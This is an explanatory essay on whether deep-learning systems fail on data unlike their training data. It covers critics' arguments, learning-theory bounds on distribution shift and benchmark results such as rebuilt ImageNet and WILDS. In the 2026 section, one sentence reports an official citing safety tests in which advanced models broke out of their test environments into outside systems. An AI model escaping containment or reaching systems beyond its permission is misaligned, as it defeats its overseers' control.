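# Do deep-learning systems fail outside their training data? The case against second-generation AI and the engineers' replies

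## The argument against second-generation AI

Deep learning is a way of making software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer writes. It underlies most of what people now call AI, from face recognition to chatbots. Since about the mid-2010s, some researchers and officials have argued that these systems are fragile and hard to control, that nobody has good reason to trust them where mistakes are serious, and that a different kind of AI should replace them. Many of the engineers who build these systems accept much of this description but disagree that the technology should be replaced.

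Prominent critics include Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and officials of DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military. In Zhang's division of AI into generations, the second generation is AI that learns its behaviour from data, chiefly by deep learning. DARPA divides AI into waves, and its second wave is nearly the same as Zhang's second generation.

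### Training and testing a deep network

A neural network is a large calculation done in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the products, and passes on a result. This continues to the last layer, where each unit stands for one possible answer ("cat", "dog"). The word "deep" refers only to the number of layers.

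A network's weights start out random, so its first answers are worthless. To train it, engineers feed in an example whose right answer, the label, they already know. A formula called the loss function measures how far off the output was, an algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The cycle then repeats with the next example. John Launchbury, who headed the information office at DARPA, puts the number of rounds at 50,000 or 100,000 and calls the networks "spreadsheets on steroids". The scale can be much larger. The network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million weights and learned from roughly a million pictures in a thousand categories, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus in his critique *Deep Learning* (2018). The language model behind a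 chatbot is trained the same way, with the next word of a text as the label.

A network with that many weights might memorise its examples, so engineers keep part of the data out of training and count the network's errors on it afterwards. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019), a news agency report on Zhang's plans, treats training on one data set and testing on another as the defining feature of the second generation. Both sets usually come from the same collection, so a good test score is evidence of generalisation (performance on examples not used in training) within that collection. It does not measure how the network performs with another camera, in another country or five years later.

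### Zhang's diagnosis

Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) make the case most fully in *迈向第三代人工智能*. They published an English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, in 2023.

The critics call the first generation of AI knowledge-driven. People encoded experts' knowledge as symbols and rules, and a program reasoned from them. MYCIN, a 1970s system, used this method to diagnose blood infections and prescribe antibiotics. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got part of its strength from chess masters who played against it while its engineers adjusted the 6,000 parameters it used to evaluate positions. The second generation is data-driven. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, relied on the layout of the board and an enormous number of games.

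Zhang and colleagues have no wish to go back. Rule-based systems are easy to explain, they write, but so far solve only deterministic problems with complete information in orderly surroundings, and people still have to enter most of the knowledge by hand. The third generation would combine explicit knowledge with learning from data. (The counting is a convention. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025*, reporting from an AI conference in Shanghai, have one Chinese academician dividing the same history into four stages and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, dividing it into two paradigms.)

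Their case against the second generation starts from the theory of why learning works at all. Take a database $D$ of pairs $(x, y)$, each an input with its label, and suppose that some true but unknown function $f$ leads from inputs to labels. The engineer chooses a family $F$ of candidate functions, which in deep learning means a network structure with every possible setting $\theta$ of its weights. Training then looks for the candidate with the smallest average loss $l$ on the database:

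$$f^* = \arg\min_{f_\theta \in F} \; E_D\,[\,l(f_\theta(x), y)\,]$$

Whether $f^*$ is anywhere near the true $f$ depends, for Zhang and colleagues, on three assumptions:

- **Independence:** the choice of the loss function and of the family $F$ does not depend on the data.
- **Large capacity:** the number of examples is vast (in the mathematics, it goes to infinity).
- **Completeness:** the training examples are complete and free of noise.

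If all three hold, $f^*$ converges to $f$ as the number of examples grows, because a deep network can approximate any function. Zhang and colleagues think this explains deep learning's successes. By 2015, a Microsoft network misclassified 3.57% of the pictures in a standard image test, compared with 5.1% for people.

The third assumption is the problem, because observation and measurement are uncertain, so data from the physical world are bound to be incomplete and noisy. The choice of network structure then matters a great deal. A network that is too simple misses the pattern, while one that is too complex also fits chance features of the training examples, which is known as overfitting. Engineers have techniques that reduce overfitting to some extent, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that with poor data, generalisation is certain to suffer badly. They add that networks tend to pick up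 recurring fragments of an image instead of meaningful parts. As an example of the networks' fragility, they give a photograph of the Alps that a network classified as a dog after an alteration too small for people to notice.

Part of this is stricter than statistics requires. Random label errors that average out to zero cancel with enough examples, so they do not prevent a learner from finding the right function. Incompleteness is the serious problem, and here the diagnosis has a gap. Zhang and colleagues mark the examples as i.i.d. in their notation, meaning that each is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. But their three assumptions do not separately include the one that most of the dispute is about, that the inputs met in use will resemble those in training.

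A training database can have too few examples of one kind of input, or it can lack another kind altogether. Both could be called incompleteness, since a complete database would cover every possible input, including whatever turned up later. If a hospital trains a network on too few X-rays from its own machine, more X-rays from that machine will help, and a test on some that it held back will show roughly how badly the network performs. But suppose the hospital has a million X-rays from that machine and then buys a different one. More X-rays from the old machine may not help, and the network's excellent test score doesn't measure how well it reads X-rays from the new one.

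### DARPA's waves and Marcus's ten concerns

DARPA had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier. Launchbury divided AI into three waves. The first is handcrafted knowledge, such as tax software, and the second is statistical learning. The third, still to come, is "contextual adaptation," in which systems build explanatory models of the world and reason with them. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as the agency's director, Arati Prabhakar described the second wave as capable of nuanced classification and prediction but with "minimal reasoning ability" and no grasp of context.

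Launchbury described second-wave systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". His example was a program that captions photographs. It usually does well, but then produces "A young boy is holding a baseball bat" for a picture that no human would describe that way. He worries that good average performance does not make each answer reliable. Someone who knows that a system is right 97 times in 100 still does not know which three answers are wrong, or how absurd they will be.

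DARPA (2018) announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for third-wave research, arguing that second-wave systems "do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited performance guarantees" and cannot explain their results. Steven Walker, then its director, said that training has to cover every eventuality and that this is "ultimately impossible".

However, the second wave came in partly because earlier methods had coped even worse with unfamiliar ground. In DARPA's own 2004 desert race for driverless cars, none got further than eight miles. The cars followed their satellite waypoints accurately, but their vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later, five cars finished. Launchbury says the big change was machine learning.

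Drawing on cognitive science, Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning. He saw several of them, such as its need for large amounts of data and the ease of fooling it, as extensions of a weakness he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had not seen before, but failed on every odd one. Given 15, they returned 14. Even numbers always end in a binary 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in that place. Marcus distinguished interpolation, which fills in between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them, and argued that the much larger networks of 2018 could still only interpolate. He also objected that deep learning presumes a stable world, that its answers cannot be fully trusted, and that engineers cannot build on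 it as they build an aircraft engine, from parts with sound guarantees. He proposed keeping it as one tool among many. Some of his list is now out of date. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried deep learning on questions like whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and chatbots now answer such questions routinely.

### Who holds the view in 2026

The charge is still made, although the systems that prompted it have been superseded. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed five security challenges from AI, the first of which was inherent technical weakness. According to Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, Wang said that deep learning is opaque, which makes its faults hard to find and correct, and that even minor changes in the input can produce errors. Wang said these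 flaws severely limit large-scale use where safety requirements are strict and tolerance for error is low. Wang also cited recent safety tests in which advanced models had broken out of their enclosed test environments and into outside systems, but did not call for a new kind of AI in the reported remarks.

Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had gone further in January, telling a conference in Chengdu that the safety boundary of generative AI is inherently uncertain (Ma, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, roughly "Generative AI is speeding up: how to guard against the new challenges"). He said that better data, training methods or model structures cannot entirely remove this uncertainty. He also said that most AI failures involve no attacker, so staged attacks, a common way of testing a network's defences, are of little use. One of his reasons is that the underlying computers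 and operating systems can never be free of design flaws, but this is equally true of any other software.

At the World Laureates Forum in Shanghai in November, He Jifeng, a computer scientist in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that AI should never become an opaque "black box". He asked developers to include formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, in their built-in safety mechanisms. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Global Times that month that the field's practice of repairing weaknesses found in finished products is becoming inadequate, because new weaknesses may emerge as models grow more capable.

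The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, also at the forum, said that AI had shown strong capabilities in solving mathematical problems, though it used existing methods and did not truly invent new ones. Even with that reservation, his remark is hard to reconcile with Prabhakar's "minimal reasoning ability". The critics' case in 2026 rests more on how little anyone knows about when these systems will go wrong than on what they cannot do.

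Some researchers still trace the problem to the design itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Memory Intelligence*, say the "inherent drawbacks" of large models include their consumption of data and computing power and "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities when a model learns new ones. They look to human memory for a remedy.

Several of these critics have something to gain from being right. RealAI, a Beijing company, sells a "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI platform, which the World Internet Conference, an industry body based in Beijing, describes as based on Zhang's third-generation theory. Tsinghua provides technical support, and the platform has users in government and finance. DARPA listed the second wave's faults while announcing a research budget. Wu has his own security theory to promote, and Dong works for an AI safety company. These interests don't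 make the critics wrong, and the companies that sell deep-learning systems have far more money at stake in the opposite answer.

### The argument in numbered premises

No single critic states the whole argument in this form, but put together it has five premises and two conclusions:

- **(1)** Guarantees for a learned system hold only for data like its training data.
- **(2)** The world in which people use the system differs from the training data, and it changes.
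- **(3)** Performance then falls, by an amount that earlier tests do not reveal.
- **(4)** The system gives no dependable warning when this happens.
- **(5)** Its makers cannot dependably correct or restrict it.
- **(6)** So it is unsafe wherever errors are grave.
- **(7)** So a different kind of AI is needed.

Premise (1) is close to a mathematical result, since the theory's convergence guarantee doesn't apply when inputs come from a different distribution from the training data. Hardly anyone denies (2), though how far the world differs from the training data varies enormously between tasks. It differs less in a board game, where the rules stay fixed, than in an economy, where they change.

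(3) does not follow from these two claims. A system without a guarantee may still work well, as most people do in a new job. Experiments are needed to find out how far performance drops and whether the drop could have been predicted, and the answers may differ between an image classifier, a weather model and a chatbot.

The argument depends on premises (4) and (5) more than the critics' examples suggest. Engineers routinely use parts that can fail, and they manage because they know roughly when the parts will fail and can take them out of service. If a network reliably recognised unfamiliar inputs and handed those decisions to someone else, a fall in its accuracy would often be only a nuisance. Xinhua's report on Zhang's plans contains the stronger complaint that people cannot predict when or how a model will fail. Wang's remark about faults that are hard to find and correct belongs under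 (5).

The step to (6) assumes that nothing around the network makes up for its faults, such as a second system that checks it or a limit on where it may operate. One can also accept (6) without going on to (7), as Wang seems to do, by keeping such systems out of dangerous work or confining them. To reach (7), the critics must show that their alternative does better under the same unfamiliar conditions, which is not obvious in advance. A hybrid that learns part of its behaviour from data is subject to premise (1) for that part, and systems built on hand-written rules did poorly in the desert race of 2004.

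## What a training distribution is, and what lies outside it

Premise (1) limits every guarantee for a learned system to data like its training data. Statisticians make "like" precise with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each kind of example. The training distribution of an animal classifier might give brown dogs on grass a high probability, dogs on boats a low one, and ultraviolet photographs zero. Nobody can write such a distribution down. Engineers have only a sample from it, and the assumption that one distribution produced the sample often simplifies how people gathered the pictures.

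### The i.i.d. assumption and what it buys

Most guarantees in learning theory assume that training and later examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution, as Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*.

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) write in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that either part of this assumption, independence or a single distribution, can fail. Ten thousand frames from a single video are not independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and they carry much less information than ten thousand separate photographs. Pictures taken after a switch to a new camera no longer come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

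When the assumption does hold, it buys a lot. Suppose an engineer finishes training a classifier and then tries it on $n$ fresh examples. Each answer is right or wrong, so the test works like $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Write $a$ for the true accuracy (the probability of a right answer on a fresh example) and $\hat a$ for the accuracy measured in the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often bad luck can push the two apart by $t$ or more:

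$$P(|\hat a - a| \ge t) \;\le\; 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. With 10,000 test examples, $t$ is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Four times as many examples would halve the margin.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, and neither does the difficulty of the task. The guarantee therefore covers a network whose workings nobody understands, provided the engineer did not use the test examples to choose the network. But $a$ belongs to the network and the distribution together. With a different distribution there is a different $a$, and the old test puts no margin around it. (Conformal prediction, a method that gives sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate, relies on nearly the same assumption.)

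Guarantees that come from training alone are much weaker. Results from the 1980s give a sufficient number of training examples, based on a measure of how flexible the family of candidate functions is. According to Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, deep networks are far too flexible, and their training sets far too small, for those results to explain why the networks work even on familiar data. So in practice, engineers rely more on the held-out test than on convergence theorems like the one Zhang and colleagues cite.

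### Three ways a distribution can change

An example consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and their joint probability splits in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one factor of a pair and leaves the other unchanged. All of them can affect a spam filter, which *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses as an example of the general problem.

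Covariate shift changes $P(x)$, the mix of inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same. Suppose a spam filter trained on students' email is used at a law firm, where messages are longer and more formal but the same messages count as spam. Label shift changes $P(y)$, the mix of labels, while each class looks as it did before. Spam might rise from a fifth of mail to three fifths after a leak of addresses. The filter still catches the same share of spam and wrongly blocks the same share of ordinary mail, so anyone who knows the new proportions can work out its new accuracy.

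Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given input. For example, a new user wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam. Training on more email from the earlier users won't help, because their labels are wrong for this person.

Covariate shift can do a lot of damage without anything new turning up. Take a classifier that is right on 98% of day images and 70% of night images. If 5% of the images are night images, it scores

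$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 70\% = 96.6\%.$$

If half the images are taken at night, the network scores 84%. Its error rate rises almost fivefold, from 3.4% to 16%, even though the network has not changed and had seen night images in training. The margin of 1.4 points around the original score did not account for this.

An engineer could have predicted the fall in accuracy by scoring the night images separately. But only 500 of the 10,000 test images were taken at night, and with 500 examples Hoeffding's margin widens to about 6 points. If the test had included no night images, a score of 98% would be consistent with any night accuracy from 0 to 100%.

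### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David and his co-authors asked what one can say in advance about a classifier that moves from a source (the old setting) to a target (the new one). Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error of a classifier $h$ in the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error in the target. For every classifier in a family $H$, Ben-David and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

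An ordinary test estimates the source error. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ, judged by how often classifiers in $H$ disagree on them. Half the divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between how often a pair disagrees in the source and how often it disagrees in the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the single classifier in $H$ for which that sum is smallest.

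The proof is short:

1. In the target, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree in the target at most half the divergence more often than in the source.
3. In the source, they can only disagree where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels, roughly by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it can't, the two look alike to the family. (Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice they approximate, and a finite sample adds a further error term.)

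$\lambda$ is different because it includes the error of $h^*$ in the target, which nobody can measure without knowing the right answers there. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) has a bound with a comparable term and states that one can neither control nor estimate it without target labels. *BP-Triplet Net for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) replaces the missing labels with pseudo-labels, which are the network's own guesses for the target inputs, but notes that these are not always correct and that the resulting gap cannot be eliminated.

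$\lambda$ can be large even when the inputs are identical. Suppose two users receive the same mail, 30% of it newsletters, and disagree about every newsletter. The divergence is zero, but any filter must misjudge each newsletter for one user or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 30%, and no amount of unlabelled email would reveal it.

The bound can also be far higher than the real error. When night images go from 5% to 50%, half the divergence is 45 points for any family that can tell night from day. The bound is then 48.4% plus $\lambda$, while the real error is 16%. Aaronson and colleagues use another quantity from earlier work, the ratio of how common each kind of input is after the change to how common it was before. No kind of image has become more than ten times as common, so no kind of error has either, and the 3.4% error can grow to at most 34%. This limit is closer, though still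 about twice the real error, and it assumes that the correct labels have not changed. If the training data had no night images, the ratio would be infinite and this method would give no limit at all.

### What no learning method can promise

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that might make up for missing target labels: the old and new inputs look similar, some classifier in the family does well in both settings, and the shift is pure covariate shift. They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the other two are not enough, whatever the algorithm.

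Their result also undermines a natural remedy, reweighting the training data to match the new mix of inputs, for instance by counting each night image ten times. Reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even when the learner can't tell the two tasks apart from the data it has. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, add that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. However, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are often easy to collect.

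An example from Aaronson and colleagues shows why no method can determine from the training data alone how to handle inputs outside it. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or a dog. One network learns to tell cats from dogs. Another learns the same thing but swaps the answers whenever that pixel is yellow. The networks agree on every training photograph and would agree on every test photograph from the same collection, so nothing in the data favours either one. But they give opposite answers to every photograph in which that pixel is yellow.

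The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the word "grue". In the version Aaronson and colleagues give, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far supports "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "emeralds are green".

Hardly anyone expects a real classifier to swap the labels "cat" and "dog" because of one pixel. If it doesn't, the reason is how the training procedure selects among functions that fit the data equally well, which the classical theorems do not cover.

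### Where "outside" begins

So far "outside" has meant a change in probabilities. Many people instead picture the training examples as a cloud of points, with a network that works inside the cloud and fails beyond it. Marcus's distinction between interpolation and extrapolation suggests this geometric picture.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction for a point inside the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point will probably fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. An image with 100 pixels is a point in 100 dimensions, and for $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion training points.

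Real images gave a similar result. Balestriero and his co-authors took a trained network's internal representations of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They conclude that deployed networks extrapolate nearly all the time, often very successfully. On this definition, the claim that a network fails outside its training data is false, because nearly every picture it classifies correctly lies outside the hull.

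*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had made the same point a year earlier, noting that data with many independent directions of variation require extrapolation even when the distribution does not change.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier researchers had measured in the wrong space. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, took the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, and used a second network to compress them into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that compressed space, most test examples lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. He also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than hull membership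 did, especially in the best networks. Closeness is also much nearer to what Marcus meant.

Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight common methods. Many corners then looked like interior points, so compression can make a point appear to lie inside a hull when it doesn't. Bonnasse-Gahot's version guards against this by keeping enough information to support the network's answers, but he tested only small networks on simple images. Both sides are right about their own coordinates. The hull is a poor way to define "outside" because whether a point lies inside it depends on the coordinates chosen.

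"Outside" can be defined in at least three other ways. An input could count as outside if it has very low probability density under the training distribution. It could also count as outside if its combination of familiar factors, such as object, pose, lighting and background, never occurred in training. Or a case could count as outside only if the mechanism that produces the data and its labels has changed. The table applies each definition to four cases. The bus is a familiar object in a new pose, and the newsletter is word for word the same as one in the training data.

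| Case | Outside the convex hull? | Very low density? | New combination? | Changed mechanism? | Will a network fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph from the test set | Almost always | No | Rarely | No | Seldom |
| Photograph of a cat with one pixel in a new colour | Yes | Yes | Only if pixel colour counts as a factor | No | Probably not |
| Bus lying on its side | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Quite possibly |
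| Newsletter that the new user wants | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the other columns matches the last one. Density wrongly flags the pixel and misses the newsletter. It is also probability per unit of volume, so stretching the brightness scale changes which images count as improbable. Comparing the old density with the new one avoids this problem, because the stretch cancels out, but it requires knowing something about the new setting.

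For images, combinations of factors such as object and pose come closest to defining what lies outside the training distribution. They also distinguish new combinations of familiar values from new values, which density does not. If the training data show buses upright and cars on their sides, an overturned bus only combines an object and a pose that are already in the data. If nothing in the data lay on its side, the pose itself is new. Marcus's networks were also tested on a new value, because their training data contained no binary numbers ending in 1.

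The trouble is that someone has to choose the factors, and there are many combinations. A thousand objects, each in 20 poses, against 10 backgrounds and in 5 kinds of light, make a million combinations. A collection of a million pictures would include each combination once only if the pictures were spread perfectly evenly, and nobody collects them that way.

Under the mechanism test, the overturned bus is inside the training distribution, because cameras form images of it in the usual way and it is still a bus. If a network fails on it, the fault lies in what the network learned. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that vision systems can fail on known objects in new light, from new viewpoints or against new backgrounds, and they relate this to learning statistical associations instead of causes. The test is useful for assigning blame, but an operator can't use it to recognize the overturned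 bus as a risky input.

The probabilistic reading is the right one for premise (1), because the guarantees are about probabilities. But it would be a mistake to use the same word for inputs that are rare in training and inputs on which a network fails.

### When a guarantee survives the shift

Recent theory has moved from showing that guarantees can fail to asking when they hold. Aaronson and colleagues study the case where the correct label and the learned function each depend on only a few features of the input. They show that, with enough training examples, low error carries over to any new setting where the features used by either function, taken together, have the same distribution as in training. All other features may change completely. For example, if neither the label nor the classifier depends on the top-left pixel, the guarantee holds whatever colour that pixel turns. With more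 training examples, the distributions need to match only approximately.

As an illustration they trained a simple statistical model (not a deep network) to predict from census data whether a Californian earned more than $50,000 a year, and then tried it on Texans. They varied how many of 711 columns of data the model could use:

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
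|---|---|---|
| About 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| About 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

No test in California would have separated the two models, but in Texas they were 9.5 points apart. The larger model relied on columns whose distribution differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues call this an association, not a test of their theorem, because they did not know which features determine income. The same problem limits the theorem's use for a deep network, since engineers seldom know which features the network depends on.

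*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that, for holomorphic functions, the error shrinks as the training data grow, even for inputs well outside the training range. These functions are so smooth that their behaviour in one region fixes their behaviour elsewhere. The rate depends on how smooth the function is and how far outside the range the inputs lie. The work concerns scientific computing, where such smoothness is sometimes realistic, but a rule that jumps from "cat" to "dog" doesn't have it.

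This result is hard to reconcile with *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which holds that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. On that view, a fitted approximation, however accurate, is not valid outside the region it was calibrated on. But the functions in *Into the danger zone* are fitted approximations, and their errors stay under control outside that region. The "only if" condition is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that an approximation remains valid in a new region when some further fact, such as smoothness, relates that region to the original one.

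*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that no algorithm can generalise uniformly over all possible variations of its environment without assumptions about how causes produce the data. No engineer needs a guarantee that broad, because "all possible variations" includes worlds where yellow pixels turn cats into dogs.

Premise (1) therefore needs a small correction. Some guarantees extend to data unlike the training data, but each depends on an assumption about the shift that unlabeled data from the new setting cannot fully confirm. The theorems don't establish that a system will fail without that assumption, because an impossibility proof needs only one conceivable task on which the system fails. Experiments are needed to find out how common such tasks are in practice.

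## How much accuracy image classifiers lose on new data

Image classification is the best field for testing premises (2) and (3), because researchers have scored thousands of models on the same sets of pictures, both before and after a change in the data.

### Two famous tests, rebuilt

The mildest way to change a test is to rebuild it with new data collected by the same method. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they returned to Flickr, the photo site the original pictures came from, and took only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then repeated the original cleaning, in which paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked out those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers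 saw each picture. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 pictures and the new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000.

Every model scored lower on the new pictures. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Points lost | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
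| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, an older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, an older method without deep learning | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

For a test set of 10,000 pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain an 11-point drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues estimate that the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress in the field.

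Newer networks tended to lose less accuracy than older ones, which suggests that overfitting to the original tests did not cause the drop. For almost a decade, researchers had been adjusting their networks and checking the results on the same test pictures. If that had inflated the scores, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of adjustment. Instead, each point gained on the original test brought about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The ranking also hardly changed. The best ImageNet network fell to third place, and the fourth rose to first.

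A simple model shows how a test can become much harder without disturbing the ranking. Suppose that the pictures in a test vary in difficulty along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that network $j$ has a skill $s_j$. It classifies a picture of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Averaging over all the pictures gives its accuracy:

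$$a_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. On this scale, a network's score on any test rises linearly with its skill, so networks' scores on one test are a linear function of their scores on another. If the new pictures are harder on average but no more varied in difficulty, every network's score falls by the same amount on the probit scale.

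The figures fit this model quite well. On CIFAR-10 the best network lost 2.9 points and the older method lost 12.5, but on the probit scale both lost 0.45. The network lost fewer points mainly because it started so close to 100%. Recht and his co-authors offer the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true explanation.

The reason the new pictures were harder is only partly known. The researchers built two more ImageNet tests from the same pool of candidates, favouring pictures that more workers had picked. On the test using pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test, compared with 11.8 points lower on the main rebuilt test. On the test using the ten most-picked pictures in each category, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three new tests used correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, but average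 accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks developed after AlexNet.

The 11-point drop may therefore depend partly on how the pictures were chosen. Ten workers' judgments give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. When researchers pick high scorers from a pool of mostly poor matches, some will have scored high by luck. The main rebuilt test may therefore have been harder than intended. Still, people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 pictures as on the old ones, including those the networks most often got wrong.

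This is stronger evidence for premise (2) than a test on unusual pictures would be, because the researchers were trying to copy a distribution, had the original instructions, and still ended up with a different one.

### Hospitals and camera traps

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten data sets in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise in real use. In one of them, a network classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the other hospital. Guessing would score about 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

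Another task is to name the animal in photographs from 323 automatic cameras. The score, macro F1, combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then weights all species equally, however rare. It fell from 47.0 with familiar cameras to 31.0 with new ones.

A lower score in a new place might only mean that the task is harder there. To rule this out, Koh and his co-authors changed the training data and, where they could, kept the test pictures the same. A network trained to find heads of wheat in European fields scored 49.6% on North American fields. When its training data included some North American fields, it scored 63.3% on the same test. So the shift lowered the score by nearly 14 points, and the North American pictures were not too hard to learn. The tumour figures lack this control, but some networks in later experiments reached 95% at the new hospital, so its slides can't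 be inherently much harder.

WILDS cannot show how common such losses are, because it includes only data sets with a large loss. The researchers also describe data sets they left out because the shift did little harm, such as those for recognising objects from cars in different places, and for judging whether a review is favourable when the reviewers or the years change. Premise (3) is therefore only sometimes true, since accuracy can fall by 23 points when the hospital changes but hardly at all when the city changes.

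The networks in these experiments date from about 2020, but *WILDS* remains a standard reference. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites it as evidence that large gaps persist under natural shifts, even for methods that excel on artificial ones.

### Accuracy on the line

Premise (3) also includes the claim that earlier tests do not show how far performance will fall. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) give the most direct reply in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, scored each on familiar and on shifted data, and plotted one score against the other on the probit scale. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, a line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On satellite pictures from later years, with each model scored in the region where it did worst, a line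 accounted for 98.4%.

Deep networks and much older methods fell on the same line. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved a model up the line but not off it. The theory gives no reason to expect such a regular pattern. Bounds like Ben-David's limit how far the two accuracies can differ, but they don't imply that every model will fall on a line and lose a substantial but predictable amount.

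However, the line is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether any of them is good enough, because drawing it requires correct labels from the new setting, at least enough to score a few models. A hospital that has only its old test score knows that a better network will probably also be better elsewhere, but it doesn't know whether to expect a loss of 3 points or 23.

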